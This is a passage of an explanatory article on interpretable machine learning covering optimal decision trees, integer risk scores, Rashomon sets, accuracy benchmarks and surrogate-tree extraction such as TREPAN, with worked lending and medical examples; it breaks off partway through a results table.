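The first part is the average prediction loss over n past cases. The loss may be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the logistic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The second part is the complexity penalty, weighted by λ. For trees, the penalty usually counts leaves. For rule lists and rule sets, it counts rules and sometimes the conditions in them. For linear models and points scores, it counts non-zero weights. For additive models, it may count the curves in use and also increase with how jagged they are.

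With 1,000 past loans and λ = 0.01, the penalty for an extra leaf equals the penalty for ten wrong predictions, so the leaf must correct more than ten mistakes to be worth adding. Developers can choose λ by testing different values on held-out data, or set it according to how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller model. They can also impose hard limits, such as at most five questions in a row.

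Simplicity doesn't guarantee that people will understand a model, or even like it. Burkart and Huber warn that a model which is too simple may misrepresent the relationship it describes, and Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work on people's resistance to very simple accounts of complicated matters. The number of leaves does agree with the ratings people gave to trees in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people found deep trees with few leaves more interpretable than shallow trees with the same number.

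For linear models, many developers replace the count of non-zero weights with the sum of their absolute values, because a computer can minimise the sum much faster. But the sum penalises large weights as well as extra ones. To get a model with only a few features, developers have to set λ so high that the remaining weights shrink too, which makes the predictions worse.

### How greedy tree growing goes wrong

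Since the 1980s, most programs have grown trees greedily, choosing one question at a time and never going back to change an earlier one. CART, the best known, tries every possible first question and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes. It repeats this within each of the two resulting groups, and so on, then prunes branches that don't help.

Suppose a bank lends to seasonal businesses, which repay if their instalments fall due in their busy season and default if they don't. It has records of 80 loans:

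| Busy season | Instalments due | Loans | Outcome | With a late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Summer | 20 | Repaid | 8 |
| Summer | Winter | 20 | Defaulted | 12 |
| Winter | Summer | 20 | Defaulted | 12 |
| Winter | Winter | 20 | Repaid | 8 |

Splitting the borrowers first by the busy season seems useless, because each group contains 20 who repaid and 20 who defaulted. Splitting them by when instalments are due seems useless for the same reason. Late payments look like a better first question, since 24 of the 40 borrowers with a late payment defaulted, compared with 16 of the other 40, so the greedy algorithm starts there. Within each of the resulting groups, neither seasonal question helps on its own. If the algorithm stops when no question helps, its tree is right 60% of the time. If it continues, the tree eventually classifies every loan correctly, but it needs eight leaves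 because both seasonal questions appear under each answer about late payments. The best tree uses only the two seasonal questions and classifies every loan correctly with four leaves.

Babbar and colleagues prove that, for any limit on depth, there are data on which a greedy tree does hardly better than chance while their own method is nearly perfect. The gap is smaller on real data. In two comparisons they cite, optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones by one or two percentage points on average, and by up to ten on some datasets. Optimal trees can also be smaller. Rudin and colleagues report that on the classic Monk 2 benchmark, CART grew a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69% of test cases, while an optimal tree with 9 leaves was right on 73%.

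### Proving that no better tree exists

That optimal tree came from GOSDT, an algorithm that Lin, Zhong and colleagues introduced in their 2020 paper *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. GOSDT minimises the loss plus λ times the number of leaves, and proves that it has found the minimum. It can do this without building every possible tree because it rules out large groups of them at once.

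GOSDT keeps two numbers for every group of training cases. The upper bound is a loss it can already achieve, at first by giving the whole group the same prediction. The lower bound is a loss that no tree can beat. It starts as the penalty for one leaf plus the unavoidable errors on cases that have identical features but different outcomes. The algorithm then tries each question that divides the group in two and adds up the bounds of the two parts. If one question's lower bound is higher than another's upper bound, the algorithm drops the first question and every tree that begins with it. As it examines smaller groups, it tightens the bounds of the larger ones. The search ends when the two bounds for the full set of cases meet.

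In the seasonal example with λ = 0.01, the four-leaf tree has an objective value of 0.04, all of it penalty. Every other tree with four or more leaves has a penalty of at least 0.04, so a search that has found this tree only needs to check those with three leaves or fewer. The best of them gets 20 of the 80 loans wrong and has an objective value of 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28, which proves that the four-leaf tree is optimal.

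GOSDT also avoids repeated work by identifying each group by the cases in it, not by the questions that led there. If two sequences of questions pick out the same borrowers, it solves that subproblem only once. If someone stops the program early, it reports how far its current tree might be from the optimum. A greedy program can't give that figure, so a developer who gets a poor greedy tree can't tell whether no tree of that size would do well or the program missed a good one.

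The proof covers only the training data and the questions available to the program. For a numerical feature such as income, each gap between two neighbouring values in the data is a possible cutoff. Thousands of cutoffs make the search far slower, so many programs try only some of them. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset where one common shortcut, skipping cutoffs between neighbours with the same outcome, lowers the best achievable accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. In practice the loss of accuracy can be small. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) introduced ConTree, which searches all the cutoffs. Its trees of depth three were 0.7% more accurate on new cases than optimal trees with coarse cutoffs, and 5% more accurate than CART's.

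Researchers developed exact methods for rule lists alongside those for trees. According to Lin and colleagues, a program called CORELS can solve, within a minute, rule-list problems that might have taken any earlier method weeks or even years. Finding the best tree is exponentially harder than finding the best rule list.

### Larger and faster searches

Heile and colleagues cite a calculation that only 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes.

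Tu and Fan (2026) have extended that limit considerably in *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees*. Once the upper questions of a tree are fixed, the best way to complete each lower branch doesn't depend on the other branches, so their program can work on many branches in parallel. They tested it on 11 datasets with up to 786,363 cases and 315 yes-or-no features, with a limit of about ten minutes per run. The table compares JT-CG, the fastest version, with CART and with STreeD, the strongest of the earlier exact programs they tested. The trees in these runs had a depth limit but no penalty on size.

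| Maximum depth | CART's training errors | JT-CG's training errors | Mean time, JT-CG | Mean time, STreeD | Proved optimal, JT-CG | Proved optimal, STreeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.0% | 24.7% | 0.07 s | 2.2 s | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| 3 | 23.5% | 21.9% | 0.4 s | 4.8 s | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| 4 | 21.4% | 19.5% | 21 s | 134 s | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| 5 | 19.3% | 17.1% | 161 s | 381 s | 9 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

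Some of the speed comes from hardware, since JT-CG did most of its work at depths four and five on a graphics processor. A sister method with access to a graphics processor proved optimality in 41 of the 44 tests at those depths, counting runs with and without a penalty. With only eight ordinary processor cores, the sister method proved optimality in 29, compared with 33 for STreeD.

A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves, so exact search can now handle many of the trees that a person could hope to study as a whole, at least when the numerical features have coarse cutoffs. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026) report in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* that exact search is practical only to a depth of three or four when every cutoff is allowed. They also found that ConTree can do worse than a greedy program if it has to stop early, because it optimizes the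 left side of a tree before it starts on the right. Their version begins with trees that depart from the greedy choice in only a few places and gradually allows more departures, so it has a decent tree whenever it is interrupted. It still reaches the optimum given enough time.

Other methods give up some or all of the proof that the tree is optimal. Babbar and colleagues noticed that good trees tend to look greedy near the leaves but not near the top. Their program, SPLIT, searches the top levels thoroughly on the assumption that everything below will be greedy, then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, and SPLIT's trees were nearly as good. A simpler variant usually took about a second. In *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees*, Hu, Chen and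 Allen (2026) start from a complete tree, such as CART's, and keep replacing branches with better ones, so the tree never gets worse. They tested this on 27 datasets. The method can certify a tree as optimal only among trees that use a reduced set of cutoffs, and they show that this restriction can exclude the true optimum.

If the best tree rates applicants higher when their pay falls, a bank would probably prefer a slightly less accurate tree that doesn't. PRAXIS, the program by Heile and colleagues, collects nearly all the trees whose objective value is within a chosen margin of the best one it finds. The bank can then discard those with unwanted features. Earlier programs could need exponential time for each tree they listed, while PRAXIS needs only polynomial time but misses a few trees.

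### Whole-number scores without rounding

People wrote points scores long before computers could optimise them. Rudin and colleagues trace them to criminal justice in the 1920s. Committees of experts chose the points in many medical scores. In others, such as the Framingham heart-risk scores, statisticians fitted an ordinary regression, then scaled and rounded the weights to whole numbers, as *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) describes.

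Rounding a regression's weights to whole numbers can discard much of the information in them. Suppose a regression gives a weight of 1.6 to debts above 40% of income, and 0.4 to each of four smaller warning signs: a late payment, a rented home, a job less than a year old and no previous account with the bank. The bank refuses anyone with a total of 1.5 or more. An applicant with only the four smaller signs has a total of 1.6, so the bank refuses her. After rounding, the weights are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so her total is zero, the same as for someone with no warning signs.

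Here the bank could multiply everything by 2.5 before rounding. The weights would become 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a cutoff of 4 would reproduce every original decision. But scaling works here only because the weights are close in size. Rudin and colleagues give an example with two large weights, 5.3 and 6.1, followed by many small ones from 0.31 down to 0.05. Together, the small ones may matter a great deal. To keep the smallest from rounding to zero, the developer would have to multiply by about ten, which would give the two large ones 53 and 61 points, too many for easy mental arithmetic. More careful methods round one weight at a time, trying both up and down and keeping whichever gives the lower loss. They work better, but they can't easily enforce further requirements, such as a limit on false alarms.

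The alternative is to search the whole-number scores directly. The computer minimises the loss plus λ times the number of non-zero weights, considering only whole-number weights in a small range, say −10 to 10. Ten features then allow 21^10 possible scores, or about 17 trillion, not counting the choice of cutoff. SLIM, an early method of this kind, minimises the number of wrong answers with a mixed-integer solver, a program for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. RiskSLIM, by Ustun and Rudin, minimises the logistic loss so that the totals correspond to probabilities. Standard solvers for linear problems can't handle that curved function, so RiskSLIM approximates it with straight lines and adds more of them wherever the approximation is too loose. Both methods can prove that a score is optimal. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues estimated that the best exact methods could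 handle thousands of cases and tens of features within an hour, which is slow for a doctor who wants to change a requirement and try again.

*FasterRisk* (2022) builds a model by adding one feature at a time, without proving that the result is optimal. At each stage it keeps several of the best partial models, so a poor first choice does less harm than in a greedy method, which keeps only one. It then scales the weights by different multipliers and rounds them to whole numbers.

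Doctors in intensive care units use the 2HELPS2B score, which was created with RiskSLIM, to estimate the risk of seizures in critically ill patients and help decide on treatment. Rudin and colleagues note that scores in medicine and criminal justice are often small enough to memorise, so nobody has to enter a person's details into a computer and risk a typing error.

Recent work has mostly changed what the search optimises. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) extends RiskSLIM with a limit on the number of questions, which can be smaller than the number of items. The apnea score, for example, has two items about body mass index, which the doctor measures only once. The method also directly optimises how well the score ranks high-risk cases above low-risk ones. Its developers ran the search on a small sample of each dataset to save time. *Learning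 an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) instead weighs the benefit of catching true cases against the harm of false alarms, at the risk levels where doctors would act. It also lets a developer require that a known risk factor never lowers the score. The problem is still NP-hard, so exact search will probably remain slow for large versions.

### Why the inputs have to mean something

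Suppose a bank's model is 3z₁ − 2z₂, and the bank approves anyone whose result is above zero. An applicant with z₁ = 1.2 and z₂ = 0.8 has a result of 2.0, so she gets the loan. This model is very easy to run by hand. But if z₁ and z₂ are each a blend of forty bank records, she can't tell why she got the loan, or whether a pay rise would help or hurt her next application. The participants in the experiment by Slack and colleagues were in the same position, because their features had only letters for names.

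She also depends on the bank for the values of z₁ and z₂. If a neural network produces them, she can reproduce only the last step of the calculation, however short the formula is.

For this reason, the methods above work best on tabular data, where each feature means something by itself, such as age or the number of past strokes. A single pixel in an image means almost nothing. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels, and they don't apply sparsity to images as they do to tables. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily processed features to match neural networks, which matters most for data like images. With images or sound, a developer often has to choose between a short formula and meaningful inputs.

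A processed feature can still be easy to understand. The share of income that goes to debt payments is a calculated quantity, and loan officers use it every day. But it can mislead someone who reads the weights one at a time, because it changes when income does. In the linear model, the applicant's risk is 17%. If her income fell from $52,000 to $39,000, her risk would rise to 23% based on the income weight alone. But with the same debt payments, the share of her income going to debt would also rise, from 31% to 41%. With both changes included, the model's estimate of her risk is 31%.

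## What simple models give up in accuracy

A bank that makes a million loan decisions a year will get 10,000 more of them wrong if it switches to a model that is one percentage point less accurate. Researchers disagree about how often choosing a readable model leads to a loss of accuracy like that.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that simple models often give up no accuracy when the data are tables of meaningful features and the outcomes depend partly on chance, as in lending, medicine and criminal justice. For example, no model can predict with certainty which borrowers will lose their jobs next year. Once a simple model has captured the main patterns, a complicated one can add little accuracy. On this view, developers who think they need a black box may not have found an accurate simple model yet, perhaps because they were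 using tree-growing algorithms from the 1980s. Rudin and colleagues want interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, except where nobody has a practical way to build one.

Other researchers point out that some relationships are complicated. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many features, and decision trees can't beat neural networks when the dataset is very large and the features are poorly defined. An extreme case is a lamp with ten switches that lights up when an odd number of them are on. Knowing the position of any one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, so an additive model with one curve per switch is right half the time. A tree that uses only nine switches does no better, and a tree that uses all ten needs 1,024 leaves. A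 person can still predict this lamp by counting the switches that are on, but most complicated tasks have no such shortcut. Nobody has found a short rule for recognising a face, and the networks that do it well have millions of parameters.

In a 2001 paper, the statistician Leo Breiman gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) cite these grades in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*. But in the same paper, Breiman also observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and the case for simple models starts from that observation.

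### The Rashomon set

Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models that do nearly as well as the best one. If F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of model f on the data, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, the set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

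If the loss is the share of wrong answers and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to include a simple model. They treat each model as a point, with models that give similar outputs close together, and assume that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ centred on a complicated model, it also contains the simple model near the centre. If it contains 50 such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least 50 simple models.

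The set is hard to measure directly, but Rudin and colleagues described a rule of thumb in 2021. If several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression, all score about the same, the set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

The argument assumes that some simple model closely approximates every complicated one. This fails for the lamp, since no tree with fewer than ten levels agrees with the true rule on more than half of the inputs. Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption for ordinary tabular data, noting that a single tree can reproduce any boosted ensemble of trees if it is deep enough, and that sparse trees can approximate deeper ones. But "simple" here only means that the model belongs to a smaller class, and the model may still be far too large for a person to reproduce. A Rashomon set could contain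 a billion trees, the smallest of which has 300 leaves. Finding out whether a particular set contains a tree with eight leaves requires a search, and exact search can now answer that question for many datasets.

### Why noise favours simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that many tables have large Rashomon sets because of noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes.

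Suppose a complicated model is wrong about 10% of borrowers and a simple one about 15%. If chance events then flip 20% of the outcomes, the complicated model's error rate becomes 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%, and the simple model's becomes 29%. The gap shrinks from five points to three. In general, when a share ρ of the outcomes flip at random, the gap between any two models shrinks to 1 − 2ρ times its original size. If the Rashomon set contains every model within ε = 4 points of the best available, and the complicated model is the best, then the simple model is outside the set before the flips and inside it afterwards.

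Noise also makes the remaining gap harder to detect. If a model's error rate is L, the variance of its errors is L(1 − L), which for the complicated model rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that random flips increase this variance. In their account, higher variance makes a model's score on the training data a worse guide to its score on new data. An analyst who checks on held-out data will notice the problem and move to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in that class are nearly as good as the best one, so the analyst has a good chance of finding one that is simpler still. When they added noise to four real datasets, the tree depth that did best in cross-validation fell. They also observed on 19 datasets that the share of good models is larger in simpler classes, and proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions.

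The amount of data also matters. In Semenova and colleagues' bound on the difference between training and test error, the term containing the variance shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records roughly halve it. A bank with millions of past loans can therefore use a more complicated model than a clinic with 500 patients, even if the outcomes are equally noisy. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a review of 143 papers and 430 datasets, is consistent with this. Neither type of model was consistently better, but neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more records or more features, though their advantage narrowed over time.

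Rudin and colleagues accept that the set can be extremely small if the outcomes follow exactly from a complicated rule. A surrogate is fitted to outcomes of this kind, because the black box it imitates adds no noise to its outputs.

### The credit-risk challenge

In 2018, the American credit-scoring company FICO released data on loan applicants for a competition to explain black box models. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers believed that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on these data. The table shows how well several models predicted default from the dataset's 23 features, averaged over ten test samples. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid.

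| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The accuracies vary by about two points from sample to sample, so the additive model's lead over the network is weak evidence that it is more accurate. But the black boxes have no advantage here. The additive model scores groups of related features, such as past delinquencies, and then combines the group scores. A person can read each part but would need a while to compute the whole model by hand.

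Smaller models did about as well. GOSDT, the exact tree program from the previous section, found a seven-leaf tree with about 72% accuracy in 8.1 seconds. A loan officer would answer at most six questions to use it. A sparse additive model with 11 features and no interactions reached 72.3%.

These models have similar accuracy on the same dataset but rely on different features. When the researchers scrambled the feature ExternalRiskEstimate, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18%, while the two-layer additive model's rose by only 1%. This is an example of the Rashomon effect, and it means that a person who has learned to predict one accurate model may be wrong about another.

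### Ten rules for intensive care

Liu and colleagues used records of 21,023 admissions to intensive care to predict how long each patient would stay. They gave the models 217 facts about each patient, such as ventilator settings and laboratory results from the first 24 hours. R² is the share of the variation in length of stay that a model accounts for, measured here on patients it hadn't seen in training.

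| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Sparse linear model | 0.19 |
| One decision tree | 0.21 |
| 1,000 boosted trees | 0.32 |
| Ten rules taken from the boosted trees | 0.31 |

The single tree's R² is a third lower than the ensemble's, but the ten rules in the last row recover nearly all of that loss. Judging by the tree alone would therefore exaggerate how much accuracy a simple model has to give up.

To find the ten rules, Liu and colleagues first trained the 1,000 trees, each three levels deep. Every path from the top of a tree to one of its nodes is a candidate rule, so there were up to 15,000. Their program then picked a few and weighted them so that the sum came as close as possible to the patients' actual lengths of stay, with a penalty on large weights. Because the program didn't try to match the ensemble's predictions, the ten rules are a naturally interpretable model rather than a surrogate.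 A hospital could use them without keeping the trees.

A doctor can use the model's ten rules as a scorecard. Suppose a patient on a ventilator has 12 distinct diagnoses and 14 recorded measurements of breath volume. One rule adds 2.93 days to the predicted stay because the patient is ventilated and has more than eight diagnoses and more than nine volume measurements. Another adds 2.35 days because the ventilated patient didn't come from the cardiac surgery unit and had no non-invasive ventilation. A third subtracts 1.82 days because the patient's highest plateau pressure, a measure of strain on the lungs, is 20, which is below the rule's threshold of 23.35. If none of the other seven rules applies, the model predicts a stay 3.46 days longer than average.

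The method also worked for predicting household income from a survey of 4,000 people. A single tree with four leaves had an R² of 0.28, 500 boosted trees had 0.55, and ten rules had 0.50. Across 25 more datasets, the median loss was about 10% of the ensemble's R² with ten rules and about 5% with 25 rules, though the loss was larger on some datasets.

Some of the accuracy that simple models seem to give up is therefore lost to weak fitting methods. Rudin and colleagues make the same point about CART, the standard greedy program, which rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set even after many runs on different samples of the data. On the other hand, an R² of 0.31 leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained. If much of that is chance, then by the noise argument simple models should do well on problems like intensive care.

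### Benchmarks with pretrained models

Neither of these comparisons included pretrained models for tables, which now lead the rankings. These are neural networks, usually trained on many artificial tables. For a new dataset, they take the labelled records as context and make predictions without changing their parameters.

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) compared one of these, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of classification datasets. CatBoost is a popular program for boosted trees, and the additive model is an explainable boosting machine, which learns its curves by boosting. The table gives average accuracy.

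| | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Additive model | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The additive model did about as well as boosted trees on two datasets and scored one or two points lower on the others. It scored 1.4 to 5.1 points below the pretrained model. Logistic regression did much worse than all three. The researchers used at most 1,600 training records per dataset, and more data might have helped the complicated models more than the simple ones.

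TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, some with more than 100,000 records, ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. A method rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of their comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In the ranking that Cheng, Gao and colleagues published in *TabAbax* in autumn 2026, the best pretrained model has 1,957 points. With settings tuned for each dataset, the boosted-tree program LightGBM has 1,368, the additive model 1,220 and a linear model 949. These ratings imply that the additive model would beat LightGBM on about 30% of datasets but the best pretrained model on only 1–2%.

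Elo counts wins but ignores their margins. TabArena's second measure is how far the lowest error that any method achieved on a dataset falls below a given method's error. On average, the lowest error is 21% below the additive model's, 18% below LightGBM's and 35% below the linear model's, but only 4% below that of the top-ranked pretrained model. The additive model often loses to boosted trees, but by a small margin, while the pretrained models have a substantial lead. That lead is recent, since the top method in the first ranking, from *TabArena* (2025), was RealMLP, a neural network that developers train separately on each dataset. By the autumn of 2026, RealMLP had fallen to 21st place.

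These benchmarks don't include small trees, rule lists or points scores, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a model a person can run by hand. An additive model with 30 curves is decomposable, but it is too large to run that way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does include trees of up to six levels, among 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, additive models and symbolic regression performed best, and the trees did clearly worse than additive models. Symbolic regression searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, and a person can run the formula if it is short. On yes-or-no questions, most of the methods scored about the same, with additive models slightly ahead. The study didn't include black boxes for comparison. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020)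 credits the statistician David Hand with an older finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets.

Eisenberg and colleagues tried to close the gap by using the pretrained model to help build a new linear formula for each case. The network finds up to 400 similar past records, and a program uses them to adjust a shared linear model. Accuracy was only 0.3 to 1.6 points below TabICLv2's. Anyone who has the formula for a case can check the arithmetic behind its scores, but can't work out the formula for the next case, because that depends on which records the network selects as similar. The model is therefore locally interpretable but not simulatable.

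### Images and text

Rudin and colleagues make their claim about tables, and the reasons behind it mostly don't carry over to images and text. A single pixel has no meaning that a short formula could use, and although a word does, its effect depends on the words around it. A score that subtracts points for "not" and for "bad" will treat "not bad at all" as a complaint. Noise also does less to narrow the gap between simple and complicated models, because people usually agree on what a photograph shows and a more complicated model can keep improving. Among the exceptions, Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little noise, where the classes are so far apart that almost any method works.

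Researchers have therefore tried to make part of an image model readable. In a prototype model, a neural network first turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers. The model compares these lists with those of its prototypes, which come from patches of training images, and keeps the best match score for each prototype. A weighted sum of these scores gives the score for each class. For a photo of a bird, the model can display the patch with the crest next to the training photo whose crest it matched.

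Suppose the network divides each photo into 49 patches and the model has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. The model then makes 98,000 comparisons per photo, and a person can't reach even the first one, because she would have to work through the network's layers by hand. In one common design, the first layer applies 64 filters at 12,544 positions, and each application takes 147 multiplications. At one multiplication per second, day and night, those 118 million multiplications would take nearly four years, and dozens of layers follow. She can't judge the matches by eye either, because the network may represent two crests that look alike to her with very different lists of numbers.

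A concept model estimates named properties from an image, then uses them to produce its answer. To identify a bird, for example, a network estimates whether it has a hooked beak or red wings, and a small decision tree or weighted sum turns these estimates into a species. A person can do this second step by hand. If she sees that the estimate for the beak is wrong, she can correct it and work out the new answer.

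The list of concepts limits the model's accuracy. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow only 1,024 combinations, and two species that match on all ten always get the same answer. Developers can add concepts, but that makes the second part of the model longer. They can also let the network pass on scores such as 0.73 instead of yes or no, but the scores may contain information unrelated to the concept's name, which would mislead a reader who relies on the name.

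A person also cannot run a concept model from the photo alone. She can reproduce only the last step, as with any formula whose inputs come from a neural network.

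## Extracting a readable tree from a black box

If a bank keeps using its black box, an auditor can still try to describe it with a global surrogate, such as a small tree fitted to the black box's decisions. She doesn't need to see inside the black box as long as she can run it.

### Fitting a tree to a model's outputs

The auditor chooses a set of inputs, which can be past records, invented cases or a mixture. She runs them through the black box, records the outputs, and fits a small tree to the resulting pairs. Finally, she runs both models on fresh inputs to see how well they agree. The inputs have to be fresh because a large tree can memorise the outputs it learned from and still be wrong about new cases.

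Write f for the black box and g for the surrogate. If the outputs are labels, fidelity is the percentage of the n fresh inputs on which the labels match:

fidelity = 100% × (number of inputs with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

If the outputs are numbers, such as risks of default, researchers often report R² instead:

R² = 1 − Σ(g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the average of the black box's outputs. R² is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 if it does only as well as predicting f̄ every time. The true outcomes don't appear in either formula.

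Suppose the bank lends to ten applicants regardless of the black box's output, to find out who repays. The auditor's surrogate approves applicants who earn at least $40,000 and rejects the rest.

| Applicant | Income | Black box | Surrogate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Defaulted |
| 2 | $27,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Defaulted |
| 3 | $31,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Repaid |
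| 4 | $36,000 | Approve | Refuse | Repaid |
| 5 | $38,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Defaulted |
| 6 | $43,000 | Approve | Approve | Repaid |
| 7 | $49,000 | Approve | Approve | Defaulted |
| 8 | $55,000 | Approve | Approve | Repaid |
| 9 | $68,000 | Approve | Approve | Repaid |
| 10 | $90,000 | Approve | Approve | Repaid |

The surrogate matches the black box on everyone except applicant 4, so its fidelity is 90%. Its accuracy is 70%, because it refuses two people who repaid (applicants 3 and 4) and approves one who defaulted (applicant 7). The black box's accuracy is 80%.

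If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the same surrogate with 90% fidelity has an R² of 1 − 1/2.4, or 0.58. Fidelity and R² figures are therefore not comparable.

Fidelity can also vary within a surrogate. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning about decision trees, gives each end point its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the black box would produce the same output there. In the table, the black box approves all five applicants the surrogate approves, but refuses only four of the five the surrogate refuses. A reader who reaches "refuse" should therefore be less sure of the black box's output than one who reaches "approve".

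The auditor also has to decide how large a tree to accept. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as minimising a measure of unfaithfulness plus λ times a measure of complexity. This objective has the same form as the one for naturally interpretable models, so the programs that search for optimal trees work here too. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out, a developer only has to replace the true labels with the black box's outputs. Another option is to fix the depth in advance, as *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) does for models that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. That paper attributes any remaining disagreement between the tree and the model to the tree's limited size and the terms available for its questions.

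### TREPAN

An ordinary tree program runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. If 1,000 records spread evenly through a tree, only about 16 reach each node after six questions, and the program has to use those to choose the seventh. An auditor with a black box doesn't have this problem, because she can invent as many inputs as she likes and have the black box label them. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) uses this approach in TREPAN, a program that extracts a decision tree from a neural network. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes a slightly later version in detail.

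TREPAN treats the network as an oracle, a source that returns a label for any input. It starts by replacing the true labels of the training records with the network's predictions. If fewer than 1,000 records reach a node, it generates enough inputs to make up the difference and uses the network to label them. These inputs must all satisfy the conditions on the path to that node. If the path requires an income under $40,000 and at least one late payment, for example, every generated applicant meets both conditions.

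Questions in the tree can be m-of-n questions, which combine n conditions and are answered yes if at least m of them hold. A bank might ask whether at least two of these three are true: income below $40,000, debt payments above 40% of income, any late payments. A tree with one condition per question would need five questions to do the same. To build an m-of-n question, TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It then tries adding conditions, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, and continues while the separation improves. The 1996 version also requires each addition to make a statistically significant difference to how the question divides the cases.

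A node becomes an end point when the network gives nearly all its inputs the same label. In the experiments, "nearly all" meant at least 95% of inputs, with 95% confidence. By Craven's derivation, this takes z²(1 − ε)/ε inputs if they all have the same label, or 52 inputs when ε = 0.05 and z = 1.645. The whole tree stops growing at 15 questions, as many as a full tree of depth four has.

Because of this limit, the order in which TREPAN expands the nodes matters. It always picks the node with the highest value of

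reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those for which the tree's current answer matches the network's. Suppose 40% of inputs reach node A, where the fidelity is 90%, and 10% reach node B, where it is 50%. A's score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and B's is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN expands B first, although only a quarter as many inputs get there. The score is the share of all inputs on which the tree disagrees with the network at that node. It is therefore also the most that further questions there could add to the tree's overall fidelity, four percentage points at A and five at B.

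Expanding the nodes in this order produces a series of trees, each with one more question than the last. A user who wants a shorter tree can take an earlier one, or have TREPAN select the tree with the highest fidelity on a separate set of cases.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets: 303 heart patients, 468 stretches of DNA that might be promoters (which switch genes on), 20,000 stretches that might code for proteins, and the voting records of 435 members of Congress. C4.5, a standard greedy program, built the ordinary trees from the true labels. The last row counts every condition in the m-of-n questions separately, while each question in the ordinary trees has only one condition.

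| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
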